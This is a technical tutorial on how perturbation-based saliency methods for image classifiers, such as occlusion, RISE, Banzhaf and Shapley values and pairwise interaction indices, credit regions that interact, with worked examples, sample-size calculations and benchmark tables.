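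An additive model can also produce a blank map when the output is measured as a probability. If the base logit is −4 and each region adds 9, hiding either region lowers the probability by only 0.007, while hiding both lowers it by 0.982, which is almost indistinguishable from the OR model. Measured in logits, hiding either region lowers the output by 9 and hiding both lowers it by 18, so the effects add.

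Probability is the right scale for finding out what would change the model's answer. In the first example, "dog" remains likely with either region hidden and becomes unlikely with both hidden, so either region is enough in practice. Logits are better for testing whether the network itself combines the regions, because they leave out the final conversion to probabilities, which compresses high and low scores. Sarpong and Commey define the model's output as the logit. Blücher and colleagues use the log of the probability to compute Shapley values and the plain probability to test explanations. Telnoff and colleagues fitted their additive sums to probabilities, so part of the shortfall in R² may come from the scale.

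With many classes, a single logit can also mislead. If a grey patch lowers every class's logit by 2, the "dog" logit falls but no probability changes. To see why the model chose "dog" over "wolf", an investigator can use the difference between those two logits. If both logits are additive over the regions, their difference is too.

Some interactions keep their sign under any change of scale that preserves the order of outputs. In an exact AND model, showing region A changes nothing while B is hidden and raises the output while B is visible. This is true for logits, probabilities or any other increasing scale, so the interaction is always positive. Interactions in exact OR and matching models keep their signs for the same reason. An interaction can vanish on another scale when each region raises the output whether the other is hidden or visible, but by different amounts, as in the first example.

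Checking both scales takes no extra runs if the model returns logits. If a two-class model returns only a probability p, ln(p/(1 − p)) recovers the logit, unless the software has rounded p to 1.

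## Using random masks to credit interacting regions

A 7×7 grid has 2^49 possible masks, which is too many to run, but running a random sample of them is feasible. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) hides about half of an image at random, thousands of times, and scores each pixel by the model's average output when that pixel is visible. When either of two dogs is enough to produce the model's output, both can score highly, because many masks hide one dog and leave the output depending on the other.

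### How RISE makes a map

For a photograph 224 pixels square, the procedure is as follows.

1. Fill a 7×7 grid with ones and zeros, choosing each cell independently. A cell gets a one with probability p = 0.5.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256×256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which turns the borders between cells into gradual fades.
3. Cut out a 224×224 window at a random position, which shifts the cells by up to 32 pixels in each direction.
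4. Multiply the image by this mask, run the model and record the probability of the class.
5. Repeat with N masks and combine the results.

The score of a pixel is

score = 1/(pN) × sum over all masks of (output for the mask) × (the mask's value at that pixel)

Petsiuk and colleagues chose the number of masks, N, by trial, using 4,000 for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet-50. They start from a small grid because switching pixels on and off independently can disturb a network much as an adversarial attack does, and because there are far too many possible pixel masks to sample well. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) point out in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* that the software subtracts the average training colour from the image before multiplying it by the mask, so hidden areas fade to that colour.

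### What the average contains

The arithmetic is simplest without the fades and shifts, when each mask either shows or hides a whole region. Covert and colleagues note that the RISE score is then the mean output over the masks that show the region. Call this the shown average, and call the mean over the other masks the hidden average. Since a mask shows the region with probability p,

mean output = p × shown average + (1 − p) × hidden average

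Rearranging gives

RISE score = shown average = mean output + (1 − p) × (shown average − hidden average)

The mean output is the same for every region in the image, so only the difference in the last bracket distinguishes the regions. A region that doesn't affect the model's output has a difference of zero, so its RISE score equals the mean output, which can be large. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues, 2020) shows one RISE map with values from 0.016 to 0.023 and another with values from 0.375 to 0.550, so no single threshold could pick out the important pixels in both.

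They fix this by computing the difference directly. In the RISE formula, they replace the weight m/p with (m − p)/(p(1 − p)), where m is the mask's value at the pixel. A mask that shows the pixel then has weight 1/p, and one that hides it has weight −1/(1 − p). This takes no extra runs and moves irrelevant pixels to about zero. The software library behind xaitk-saliency's *RISEStack* uses this version by default.

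The fades and shifts in the full method tie each pixel's mask value to those of its neighbours, so a pixel beside an important region gets part of that region's credit. For studying interactions, hard-edged masks on a fixed grid are easier to interpret, because their scores refer to the same regions as an occlusion map.

### Banzhaf and Shapley values

At p = 0.5 every mask is equally likely, and the difference between the two averages is called the Banzhaf value:

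Banzhaf value of i = 1/2^(n−1) × sum of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] over all sets S that leave out i

This is the average amount that region i adds to the output, with equal weight on each of the 2^(n−1) contexts. The Shapley value averages the same amounts but gives equal weight to each context size. It computes a separate average for each number of other visible regions, from 0 to n − 1, and then takes the mean of those n averages.

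*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) expresses occlusion, RISE, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value as weighted sums of the same masked outputs, with very different weights. The Banzhaf value corresponds to masks that show each region with probability 0.5. With 49 regions, about 95% of these masks show between 18 and 31 regions, so the Banzhaf value depends very little on how the model treats a nearly complete image. Occlusion removes a region only when all the others are visible, a context that has a weight of 1/49 in the Shapley value and 1/2^48 in the Banzhaf value.

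Shapley values add up to the full drop in output, but Banzhaf values need not. Suppose a model outputs 0.8 when at least one of three dogs is visible. Each dog has a Shapley value of 0.267 and a Banzhaf value of 0.2, so the Banzhaf values add up to only 0.6. With k such dogs, each has a Shapley value of 0.8/k and a Banzhaf value of 0.8/2^(k−1), because a dog raises the output only when all the others are hidden. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) derives the Banzhaf formula for clusters of interchangeable training examples. The same formulas hold for k regions that the model needs together, because each region then raises the output only when all the others are visible.

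Whether the rapid shrinkage is a fault depends on the purpose. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) considers sellers who might copy their own data to earn more. Under the Banzhaf value, a seller's total payment stays the same after the first copy and then falls towards zero, which discourages copying, whereas under the Shapley value it rises with each copy. But in a photograph of ten sheep, where any one sheep is enough to identify the class, the shrinkage is unwelcome because it makes every sheep look unimportant.

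With the Banzhaf value, every run counts towards every region's score, in either its shown average or its hidden average. Wang and Jia (2022) prove in *Data Banzhaf* that this reuse cuts the number of runs their error guarantee requires by a factor of n, compared with sampling separately for each item. Masks drawn at other fixed values of p allow the same reuse, and their shown-minus-hidden difference belongs to the same broad family of values. Wang and Jia overlook this when they state that no other value in that family allows such reuse.

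### The four models under random masks

In the four two-region models introduced earlier, the difference for region A depends on how often B is visible:

| Model | Difference at any p | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | RISE score at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| AND | 0.8p | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.4 |
| OR | 0.8(1 − p) | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
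| Matching | 0.8(2p − 1) | −0.48 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.4 |

At p = 0.5, the differences equal the Shapley values of these models. Both OR regions get credit, which they didn't under occlusion, but the map still can't show whether or how the regions interact. The RISE scores do differ between the models, but only because the models' mean outputs differ, and in a real photograph those means also depend on everything else in the image.

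Random masks do worse than occlusion on the matching model. Occlusion finds a drop of 0.8 for each region. With random masks at p = 0.5, the rises and falls from showing A cancel out, as they do in its Shapley value, so A scores no higher than a region the model ignores.

Changing p distinguishes the models because, with two regions, the difference changes with p at a constant rate equal to the interaction: 0 for additive, +0.8 for AND, −0.8 for OR and +1.6 for matching. With more regions, the rate for one region is the sum of its interactions with all the others, each averaged over the masks at that p. A region therefore has mostly synergies if its difference grows with p, and mostly redundancies if its difference shrinks. Opposite interactions can cancel in this sum. The rate doesn't show which other regions are involved, though the same masks can give estimates for pairs. Changing p also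 changes how much of the image is grey, so the false interactions that grey patches create can affect the rate.

The difference approaches the single drop that occlusion measures as p approaches 1, and the gain from showing one region on an empty image as p approaches 0. The average difference over all values of p from 0 to 1 is the Shapley value.

### Choosing how much to show

If a mask shows each region independently with probability p, it shows all k regions in a group with probability p^k and hides them all with probability (1 − p)^k. A high p therefore suits outputs that need all k regions together, while a low p suits outputs that need only one of them. In 4,000 masks, six regions are all visible about 1,049 times at p = 0.8 and about 63 times at p = 0.5, but probably never at p = 0.2. For hiding all six, the counts at p = 0.8 and p = 0.2 are swapped. When the investigator doesn't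 know which kind of interaction to expect, p = 0.5 is a reasonable compromise, but it works poorly for large groups of either kind. For example, it shows all ten regions of a group in only about 4 of 4,000 masks.

Cell size matters for the same reason. At p = 0.5, a feature inside one cell is fully visible in half the masks, but one spread over four cells is fully visible in only 6%. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, warns about combining small cells with low p. Grids finer than about 12×12 gave noisy maps unless the number of masks exceeded 10,000. Extreme values of p also waste runs. On a 7×7 grid with p = 1/49, more than a third of masks hide the entire image.

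Brunke and colleagues tested whether RISE maps converge. They made three maps of each image, each from an independent set of 32,768 masks, four times the largest number in the original RISE paper. They counted the maps as converged if they differed by less than a threshold. At p = 0.5 on a 7×7 grid, the maps converged for only 389 of 1,000 photographs. The exact count means little because the threshold was chosen partly by eye, but many maps were clearly still noisy. For one photograph of goldfish, the maps converged at p = 0.1 but not at 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.

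No value of p is best for every image. DIANNA's *Source code for rise_image* tunes p automatically unless the user sets it. Xplique, another software library, keeps the original value of 0.5. To look for interactions, an investigator can run a low and a high value of p and compare the maps, which doubles the computation.

### How many masks

If the output varies across masks with standard deviation σ, the shown-minus-hidden difference has a standard error of about σ/√(N·p(1 − p)), or 2σ/√N at p = 0.5. With σ = 0.3, the standard error is 0.085 for 50 masks and 0.009 for 4,000. Two redundant dogs with a difference of 0.4 each would be detectable even with 50 masks. Eight redundant dogs would have a difference of only 0.006 each, too small to distinguish from zero even with 4,000 masks.

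RISE maps made from few masks are noisy. *GeoXplain* (2026), which explains weather-forecasting models, compared RISE maps from independent sets of masks. Over a small set of test cases, their average correlation rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for medical images, gives the need for thousands of masks as the main drawback of RISE. In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues used 5,000 masks on a 16×16 grid to explain object detectors, which draw boxes around the things they find. This took about 70 seconds per image for one detector and 170 for another. A 30×30 grid with the same number of masks gave speckled maps.

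A linear regression can estimate each region's credit more accurately from the same runs. Suppose region A is irrelevant and region B is important, but the masks that show A happen to show B slightly more often than usual. The simple difference then gives A some of B's credit. Fitting all regions at once corrects for this overlap. Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) prove in *Kernel Banzhaf* that if the regression uses every possible mask and codes each region as +½ when visible and −½ when hidden, its coefficients are exactly the Banzhaf values. With a random sample of masks, the coefficients are estimates, and the researchers reduce the error further by also running each mask's complement, which swaps the visible and hidden regions.

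Liu and colleagues compared the simple difference with the regression on eight tabular datasets, using 20 runs per feature. The median squared error, relative to the squared size of the true values, was between 0.037 and 0.055 for the simple difference and at most 0.0012 for the regression. On a 7×7 grid, 20 runs per region would be 980 masks. The regression's advantage should be smaller for images with strong interactions, because the regression treats whatever an additive model can't fit as noise.

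### Deletion, insertion and pointing

Petsiuk and colleagues judge a map by three tests, which later papers have widely adopted:

- **Deletion** removes pixels from the most to the least important, setting them to a constant, and measures the area under the curve of the class probability. A low area is good.
- **Insertion** starts from a blurred image and restores pixels in the same order. A high area is good.
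- **Pointing** checks whether the highest point on the map falls inside a box that a person drew around the object.

The RISE paper compared its method with occlusion, LIME and Grad-CAM. The occlusion test used a 64-pixel square that moved 8 pixels at a time. Grad-CAM uses the network's internal signals and gradients instead of masks.

| Method | ResNet-50 deletion | ResNet-50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
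|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE did best on every measure and occlusion did worst, but they used very different amounts of computation. Occlusion's square has 441 positions in a 224-pixel image, while LIME used 1,000 masks and RISE used 4,000 or 8,000.

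The pointing test did not compare RISE with occlusion, and all the other methods tested needed access to the network's internals. On VGG16, RISE hit the object in 87.3% of cases on one dataset and 50.7% on another, compared with 80.0% and 49.6% for the best other method. On ResNet-50, RISE scored slightly below the best other method on both datasets.

A later study separates the effect of random masks from the effect of more runs. Pihlgren and Främling, whose comparison of grids and superpixels also circulated as *Smooth-edged Perturbations Improve Perturbation-based Image Explanations* (2024), also tested several ways of choosing masks. With RISE's formula, their score for the quality of a map, where higher is better, came out as follows:

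| Masks | Number of masks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One region hidden at a time | 50 | 13.3% |
| All but one region hidden | 50 | 14.9% |
| Random, p = 0.5 | 50 | 16.0% |
| Random, p = 0.5 | 400 | 22.9% |
| Random, p = 0.5 | 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.6% |
| At most three regions hidden, or at most three shown | 4,000 or 8,000 | 17.8% |

With equal compute, random masks beat occlusion by 2.7 points, and using thousands of them added another 9.6 points. Thousands of masks that hide or show only a few regions scored just 17.8%, so extra runs alone don't explain the result. The fades also helped. On the grid, scoring each pixel separately by how strongly each mask dimmed it raised the average for RISE's formula from 15.9% to 17.6%. The study did not test the random shifts.

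Regression needs more masks than unknowns. With 50 random masks, LIME's linear fit scored only 6.8%, probably because it had to estimate 49 weights and a constant from 50 outputs. With 400 masks it scored 24.1%, slightly higher than RISE's formula scored.

The gain from random masks is indirect evidence of interactions. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, show that if a model is additive, or an increasing function of an additive score, Shapley values put its features in the best possible order for these tests. Occluding one region at a time gives the same order in such a model, so random masks could not improve it. Part of the gain could still come from the colour used to replace occluded regions, because Pihlgren and Främling used one colour to make the maps and another to test them.

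### Interactions in the test scores

A good deletion or insertion score doesn't show that a map has found an interaction. These tests use only the order of the pixels, and the two regions ranked highest could be additive, redundant or jointly needed. The curves contain more information than the area under them. If A and B come first in the order, deleting A leaves the OR model's output unchanged and then deleting B removes it, while inserting A alone restores it in full. With the AND model, deleting A alone removes the output, and inserting A restores nothing until B is inserted too. Averaging the areas over many images hides this pattern.

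Insertion can even penalise a map for giving redundant regions equal credit. One of Hama and colleagues' examples has three features that add 3, 2 and 1 to the output when shown alone, and an interaction between the first two that can take different values. With an interaction of −1.5, the Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. The outputs during insertion are:

| Order of insertion | After one feature | After two | After three | Total |
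|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (by Shapley value) | 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 11 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 11.5 |

The second order does better on insertion because feature 2 partly repeats feature 1, so feature 3 adds more once feature 1 is present. The Shapley order does better on deletion because removing features 1 and 2 leaves an output of 1, while removing features 1 and 3 leaves 2. A method that credits both members of a redundant pair can therefore do well on deletion and lose on insertion. Pointing is even less informative about redundancy, because a map of two dogs passes if its highest point is on either one.

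The limitation applies to any map with one score per region. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) adds up the errors such scores make in predicting the effect of inserting each possible set of features. For functions that multiply features together, it proves that this total has a lower bound whatever the scores, and finds that the bound grows exponentially with the number of features. Some of that growth occurs because the number of sets doubles with each added feature.

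In the AND model, if regions A and B get scores a and b, the errors for showing A alone, B alone and both are |a|, |b| and |0.8 − a − b|. These errors add up to at least 0.8 for any a and b, and the total is exactly 0.8 whether both scores are 0.4 or both are zero. A single score of 0.8 for the pair, counted only when both regions are visible, gives zero error. You et al. prove that the right groups can achieve zero error for any polynomial, with at most one group per term, but the proof assumes that the terms are already known.

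## Testing pairs of regions

Scores for the right groups of regions can predict outputs that scores for single regions cannot, but an investigator rarely knows those groups in advance. Pairs are the easiest groups to start with, and a 7×7 grid has few enough pairs to test them all.

### Hiding every pair

The most direct method extends occlusion by one step. After the usual 50 runs, the investigator hides each pair of regions in turn and leaves the rest of the image visible. The 1,176 pairs on a 7×7 grid bring the total to 1,226 runs. The interaction between regions i and j is then

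v(N) − v(N∖i) − v(N∖j) + v(N∖{i, j})

Only the last term requires a new run of the model, because the others come from the occlusion map. In the photograph with two dogs, the result is 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0 = −0.8, even though occluding either region alone doesn't change the output.

The number of runs grows quickly with finer grids and larger groups. A 14×14 grid needs 19,307 runs, and hiding every group of three on a 7×7 grid would add 18,424.

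With a fixed replacement there is no sampling error, but small errors in the outputs add up. Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026), in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, study simplified stand-ins for a model. If every masked output of the stand-in is within ε of the model's, its pair interactions are within 4ε of the model's and its k-way interactions within 2^k × ε. Similarly, if software rounds probabilities to two decimals, each can be off by up to 0.005, and a pair interaction by up to 0.02.

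Hiding pairs can fail in the same way as hiding single regions. In the photograph with three dogs, any one dog is enough for an output of 0.8, so hiding two never changes the output.

| Visible dogs of the pair | Output with the third dog visible | Output with the third dog hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| First only | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Second only | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Neither | 0.8 | 0 |
| **Interaction** | **0** | **−0.8** |

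The average over the two contexts is −0.4, so varying the context reveals an interaction that testing only in the complete image misses. Hiding every group of three regions would also reveal the interaction among these dogs, but it would miss an interaction among four.

### A second context

Archipelago, a method by Tsang and colleagues, tests every pair of regions in two contexts, one with all other regions visible and one with all of them hidden. On a 7×7 grid this takes 2,452 runs. With all other regions hidden, the interaction between any two interchangeable dogs is −0.8, however many dogs are in the photograph. Archipelago squares the two interactions before averaging them so that a positive and a negative cannot cancel. Squaring also discards the sign, so the original values are worth keeping.

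Testing pairs in the complete image remains useful when an effect requires many features to be present together. One artificial function used to test Archipelago has 40 features and includes two groups of 20 that must each be present in full. Archipelago ranked every interacting pair above all the others. Random masks that keep each feature with probability 0.5 would be impractical here, because they show all 20 features of a group only about once in a million masks.

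Testing a pair in both the complete and empty images can still miss an interaction that appears only when some, but not all, of the other regions are visible. Suppose a model recognises a flock from any three of five sheep. It still recognises the flock when two sheep are hidden from the complete image, because three remain, but it needs more than the two sheep added to the empty image. Every pair therefore has zero interaction in both contexts. With exactly one of the other three sheep visible, the interaction is +0.8, and with two visible it is −0.8.

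Tsang and colleagues expect such cases to be rare. To check, they added contexts one at a time for 100 ImageNet photographs and recorded how much the list of strongest pairs changed. Adding the empty context to the full one changed the list a great deal, so it is worth using both. Adding random contexts after that changed it little, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because each new context counts for less in a running average and the list would tend to settle anyway.

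### One set of random masks for all pairs

Random masks sample many contexts at once, and the same masks can serve every pair.

1. Draw N masks that show each region with probability 0.5, and run the model on each.
2. For one pair, sort the masks into four groups: both regions visible, only i, only j, or neither.
3. Average the outputs in each group.
4. Add the averages for "both" and "neither", then subtract the other two.
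5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the next pair, using the same masks and outputs.

With three interchangeable dogs, the averages are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. The last is 0.4 because the third dog is visible in half of the masks that hide the other two. The estimate is therefore 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4.

Investigators can reuse masks from an earlier analysis if they kept the outputs. For example, *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) uses 1,023 masks on a 16×16 grid to compare group averages for single patches. The same runs could give estimates for all 32,640 pairs of patches, though with only about 256 masks per group.

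*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for this kind of reuse. It replaces the group averages with a weighted sum of all the outputs. For a pair at p = 0.5, each output has a weight of +4/N if the mask shows both regions or neither, and −4/N if it shows only one. This sum is noisier than the group averages because its error depends on the size of the outputs as well as their spread. If the outputs average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, its error is almost twice that of the group averages.

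### How many masks a pair needs

Let σ be the standard deviation of the outputs within a group. For a single region, each of the two groups has about N/2 masks, so each average has variance 2σ²/N. The variances add up to 4σ²/N, which gives the standard error of 2σ/√N used earlier. For a pair, each of the four groups has about N/4 masks, so each average has variance 4σ²/N. The variances add up to 16σ²/N, which gives a standard error of 4σ/√N. In general, k regions divide the masks into 2^k groups, and the standard error is 2^k × σ/√N.

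| Regions in the interaction | Groups | Masks per group, N = 4,000 | Standard error, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2,000 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,000 | 0.019 |
| 3 | 8 | 500 | 0.038 |
| 6 | 64 | about 63 | 0.304 |

At other values of p, the standard error for a pair is σ/(√N × p(1 − p)), so moving p moderately away from 0.5 increases the error only slightly. Changing p can also reveal interactions that cancel at p = 0.5. For the five sheep, the pair estimate tends to zero at p = 0.5, but to +0.20 at p = 0.3 and −0.20 at p = 0.7.

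Estimating a pair's interaction as precisely as a single region's effect takes four times as many masks. The statistician Andrew Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) adds another factor of four by assuming that an interaction is half the size of a single effect. That is a reasonable guess for medical treatments but not for redundant regions. An interaction twice the size of the single effect needs no larger sample than the single effect does (Gelman, 2023). Two interchangeable dogs are such a case, with single differences of 0.4 and an interaction of −0.8. The ratio stays at two for any number of interchangeable dogs, but with eight the pair interaction is only −0.0125, well below the standard error for 4,000 masks.

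Testing many pairs requires a higher threshold for each one. At the usual 5% level, 1,176 pairs with no interaction would produce about 59 false findings. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 4.1 standard errors. With 4,000 masks and σ = 0.3, an estimate must then exceed 0.078 instead of 0.037. The correction remains valid even though the pairs share masks. For all 18,424 triples, the threshold would be about 0.18.

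An interaction of 0.1 needs about 3,500 masks to have an 80% chance of passing the pair threshold, and one of 0.05 needs about 14,000. With fewer masks, the estimates that pass are also too large on average. In an example from Gelman (2018), a test has a 10% chance of detecting a real effect, and its significant estimates average more than three times the true value. With 4,000 masks, an interaction of 0.05 passes the pair threshold about 7% of the time, and when it does, its estimate is at least 0.078. Measuring the pairs that pass again with new masks gives a fairer estimate of their size.

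This correction deals only with sampling error. It does not apply to hiding every pair with a fixed replacement, and it cannot remove false interactions caused by grey patches.

### What the interaction indices measure

The two procedures average over different contexts, so they measure different quantities. Δ(T) denotes the interaction between regions i and j when T is the set of other visible regions.

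The Möbius coefficient of a pair is Δ(∅), its interaction when all other regions are hidden. Each masked output is a sum of the coefficients of single regions, pairs and larger sets.

The Banzhaf interaction index is the unweighted average of Δ(T) over all 2^(n−2) contexts. The four-group comparison at p = 0.5 estimates this average. The index measures how a pair interacts when about half of the other regions are visible.

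The Shapley interaction index instead gives each context size equal weight, as the Shapley value does. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) describes this index as region i's Shapley value when region j is always visible minus its Shapley value when j is always hidden.

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) fits amounts for single regions and pairs so that their sums match the output on all masks as closely as possible. The fit must be exact for the full and empty images, and masks that are nearly full or nearly empty get the most weight. If all masks have equal weight instead, the pair amounts equal the Banzhaf interaction index. A regression with pair terms on random masks at p = 0.5 therefore estimates the same quantity as the four group averages.

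Computing Faith-Shap exactly requires the output for every mask. The algorithm in *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) handles 20 features, or about a million masks, in under 10 seconds, but 49 regions have far too many masks to compute.

The indices can differ even in sign. The table gives their values for a pair of regions in three models, each of which outputs 0.8 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Adding regions that a model ignores would not change any of these values.

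| Measure | Any one of three | All three needed | Any two of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction in the complete image | 0 | +0.80 | 0 |
| Möbius coefficient | −0.80 | 0 | +0.80 |
| Banzhaf index | −0.40 | +0.40 | −0.20 |
| Shapley index | −0.40 | +0.40 | 0 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | −0.53 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.40 | +0.40 | −0.08 |

The Shapley–Taylor index is another weighted average, and it gives more weight to contexts with few visible regions. In the last column, two regions are jointly needed when the other two are hidden, and interchangeable when exactly one of the others is visible. Each index weights these two situations differently.

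*High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) covers the general case of a model that needs at least k of n features. The Shapley interaction of every pair is zero (unless k is 1 or n), while the Banzhaf interaction can be positive or negative. The paper gives 2k = n + 3 as the point where the sign changes, but it should be 2k = n + 1. For example, if the model needs any two of three features, a pair's interaction is positive when the third is hidden and equally negative when it is visible, so the average is zero.

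Tsai and colleagues describe a team of 11 in which each member adds 1 to the payoff and each pair subtracts 0.1, but a lone worker earns nothing. They argue that a pair's interaction should be close to −0.1. Faith-Shap gives −0.091 and Banzhaf −0.113, but Shapley gives 0 and Shapley–Taylor +0.1. The last two indices give more weight to small teams, where the requirement for a second worker matters most.

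For most image work, the Banzhaf index is the practical choice because the four averages behind it are easy to compute and inspect. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that a negative index does not distinguish two features that substitute for each other from one that switches the other off. Suppose the output is 0.8 when only A is visible and 0 otherwise. The interaction is −0.8, as for two interchangeable dogs, but here B cancels A. The four averages distinguish these cases, so they are worth reporting with the index.

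The size of a regression's interaction estimate also depends on the coding of the regions. With ±½ coding, the estimate equals the four-run contrast. Gelman's simulations show that ±1 coding divides both the estimate and its standard error by four, so significance stays the same but the size no longer matches the contrast.

### Patches and words in CLIP

In *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) measured pair interactions in CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image. The main version of CLIP they used divides the image into a 7×7 grid of patches. Their method, FIxLIP, hides random patches and words, then approximates the resulting scores as the sum of a constant, a term for each patch or word, and a term for each pair.

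CLIP processes the image and the caption separately, so the researchers could match every masked image with every masked caption with little extra computation. About 1,450 of each would produce the 2^21 (roughly 2.1 million) scores in their budget. But these scores are not independent. At the upper limit of the variance bound they prove, m masked images and m masked captions are only as informative as m/2 independent combinations. Pairs of patches probably benefit least, because recombining captions creates no new image masks.

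One test used pictures made of four ImageNet photographs each, with captions that named up to four objects. A good explanation should give a word positive interactions with the patches that show its object and negative interactions with the other patches. The score is the share of total interaction strength with the correct sign, averaged over 500 inputs, and random explanations score 0.25.

| Method | One object | Two objects | Four objects |
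|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (single scores) | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values (single scores) | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Banzhaf values (single scores) | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| XCLIP (word–patch pairs only) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, Banzhaf, p = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Methods that give each patch a single score were bound to do badly with several objects, because that score cannot be high for "dog" and low for "car" at the same time. Baniecki and colleagues call the test a sanity check, and it does not test pairs of patches, such as two redundant dogs. XCLIP did best with several objects but poorly on deletion and insertion. They attribute its poor results to the fact that it leaves out single effects, as well as interactions within the image or within the caption.

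The best p also depended on the use in deletion and insertion tests averaged over 1,000 inputs. Explanations fitted at p = 0.7 did better with up to half of the input deleted, and those fitted at p = 0.3 did better when more was deleted. In one example, the strongest interaction linked the word "doll" to a patch containing the printed word "dollar", which suggests that CLIP was matching the spelling rather than the object. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies the same pair model to a medical version of CLIP.

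Pair terms can greatly improve a prediction. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) reports that adding all 45 pair terms for ten components inside a DNA model raised R² on unseen combinations from 0.517 to 0.888. But the number of terms grows quickly with the number of regions. On a 7×7 grid, a model with every pair has 1,226 unknowns, so an ordinary regression needs at least 1,226 masks, and exhaustive pair occlusion takes that many runs. A version of CLIP with 196 patches and 30 words has 25,425 pairs.

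Baniecki and colleagues reduce this number by keeping the 72 patches and words with the largest single scores, which leaves 2,556 pairs. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) keeps only the top 10% of features in its masking test. Such a screen can remove the regions an investigator is looking for. Ranking regions by their single drops discards both redundant dogs. Ranking them by Banzhaf values would keep the dogs but discard both regions of the matching model, whose Banzhaf values are zero.

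## Finding larger combinations among hundreds of parts

Testing every combination avoids discarding regions that interact, but is feasible only for small combinations. A 7×7 grid has 1,906,884 groups of five regions, and a film review of 1,000 words has about 8 trillion groups of five words. An ordinary regression with a term for each group would need at least as many runs as there are groups.

Methods for larger combinations instead assume that few interactions matter (sparsity) and that most of those involve few parts (low order). *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) shows that low order alone is not enough, using neural additive models, which add up the outputs of small networks that each take only some of the features as input. For these models, finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction is extremely hard (formally Σ₂ᴾ-hard, which most theorists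 think is worse than NP-hard), even if no interaction exceeds a fixed size. The problem becomes tractable when the interacting features fall into small, separate groups.

The standard tool for sparse problems is LASSO, a regression that penalises the total size of its coefficients and so sets most of them to zero. The number of runs it needs grows with the number of terms that matter, but only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. It still needs a full list of candidates, which is feasible for all combinations of up to three cells on a 7×7 grid (19,650 terms) but not for groups of five among 1,000 words.

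LASSO also can't find an effect that isn't in its list of candidates. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) points out that more measurements won't fix a model that includes only single effects. Masks that can recover sparse single effects may still be too few or too similar to recover pairs.

### The Fourier expansion

Möbius coefficients build the model's output from AND terms, which count only when all their regions are visible. The Fourier expansion builds the same output from parity terms, which depend on whether the number of visible regions in a set is even or odd:

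v(S) = sum over all sets T of F(T) × (−1)^|S∩T|

Here |S∩T| is the number of regions in T that the mask shows. The factor is +1 if that number is even and −1 if it is odd. Each coefficient F(T) is an average over all 2^n masks:

F(T) = average over all masks S of v(S) × (−1)^|S∩T|

For the two-region AND model, the outputs with neither region, A only, B only and both are 0, 0, 0 and 0.8. The coefficient for A gives a minus sign to the masks that show A, so it is (0 − 0 + 0 − 0.8)/4 = −0.2. The coefficient for the pair gives a minus sign to the masks that show exactly one region, so it is (0 − 0 − 0 + 0.8)/4 = 0.2. The other models work the same way:

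| Model | F(∅) | F({A}) | F({B}) | F({A, B}) | Banzhaf interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| OR | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Matching | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | +0.4 | +1.6 |

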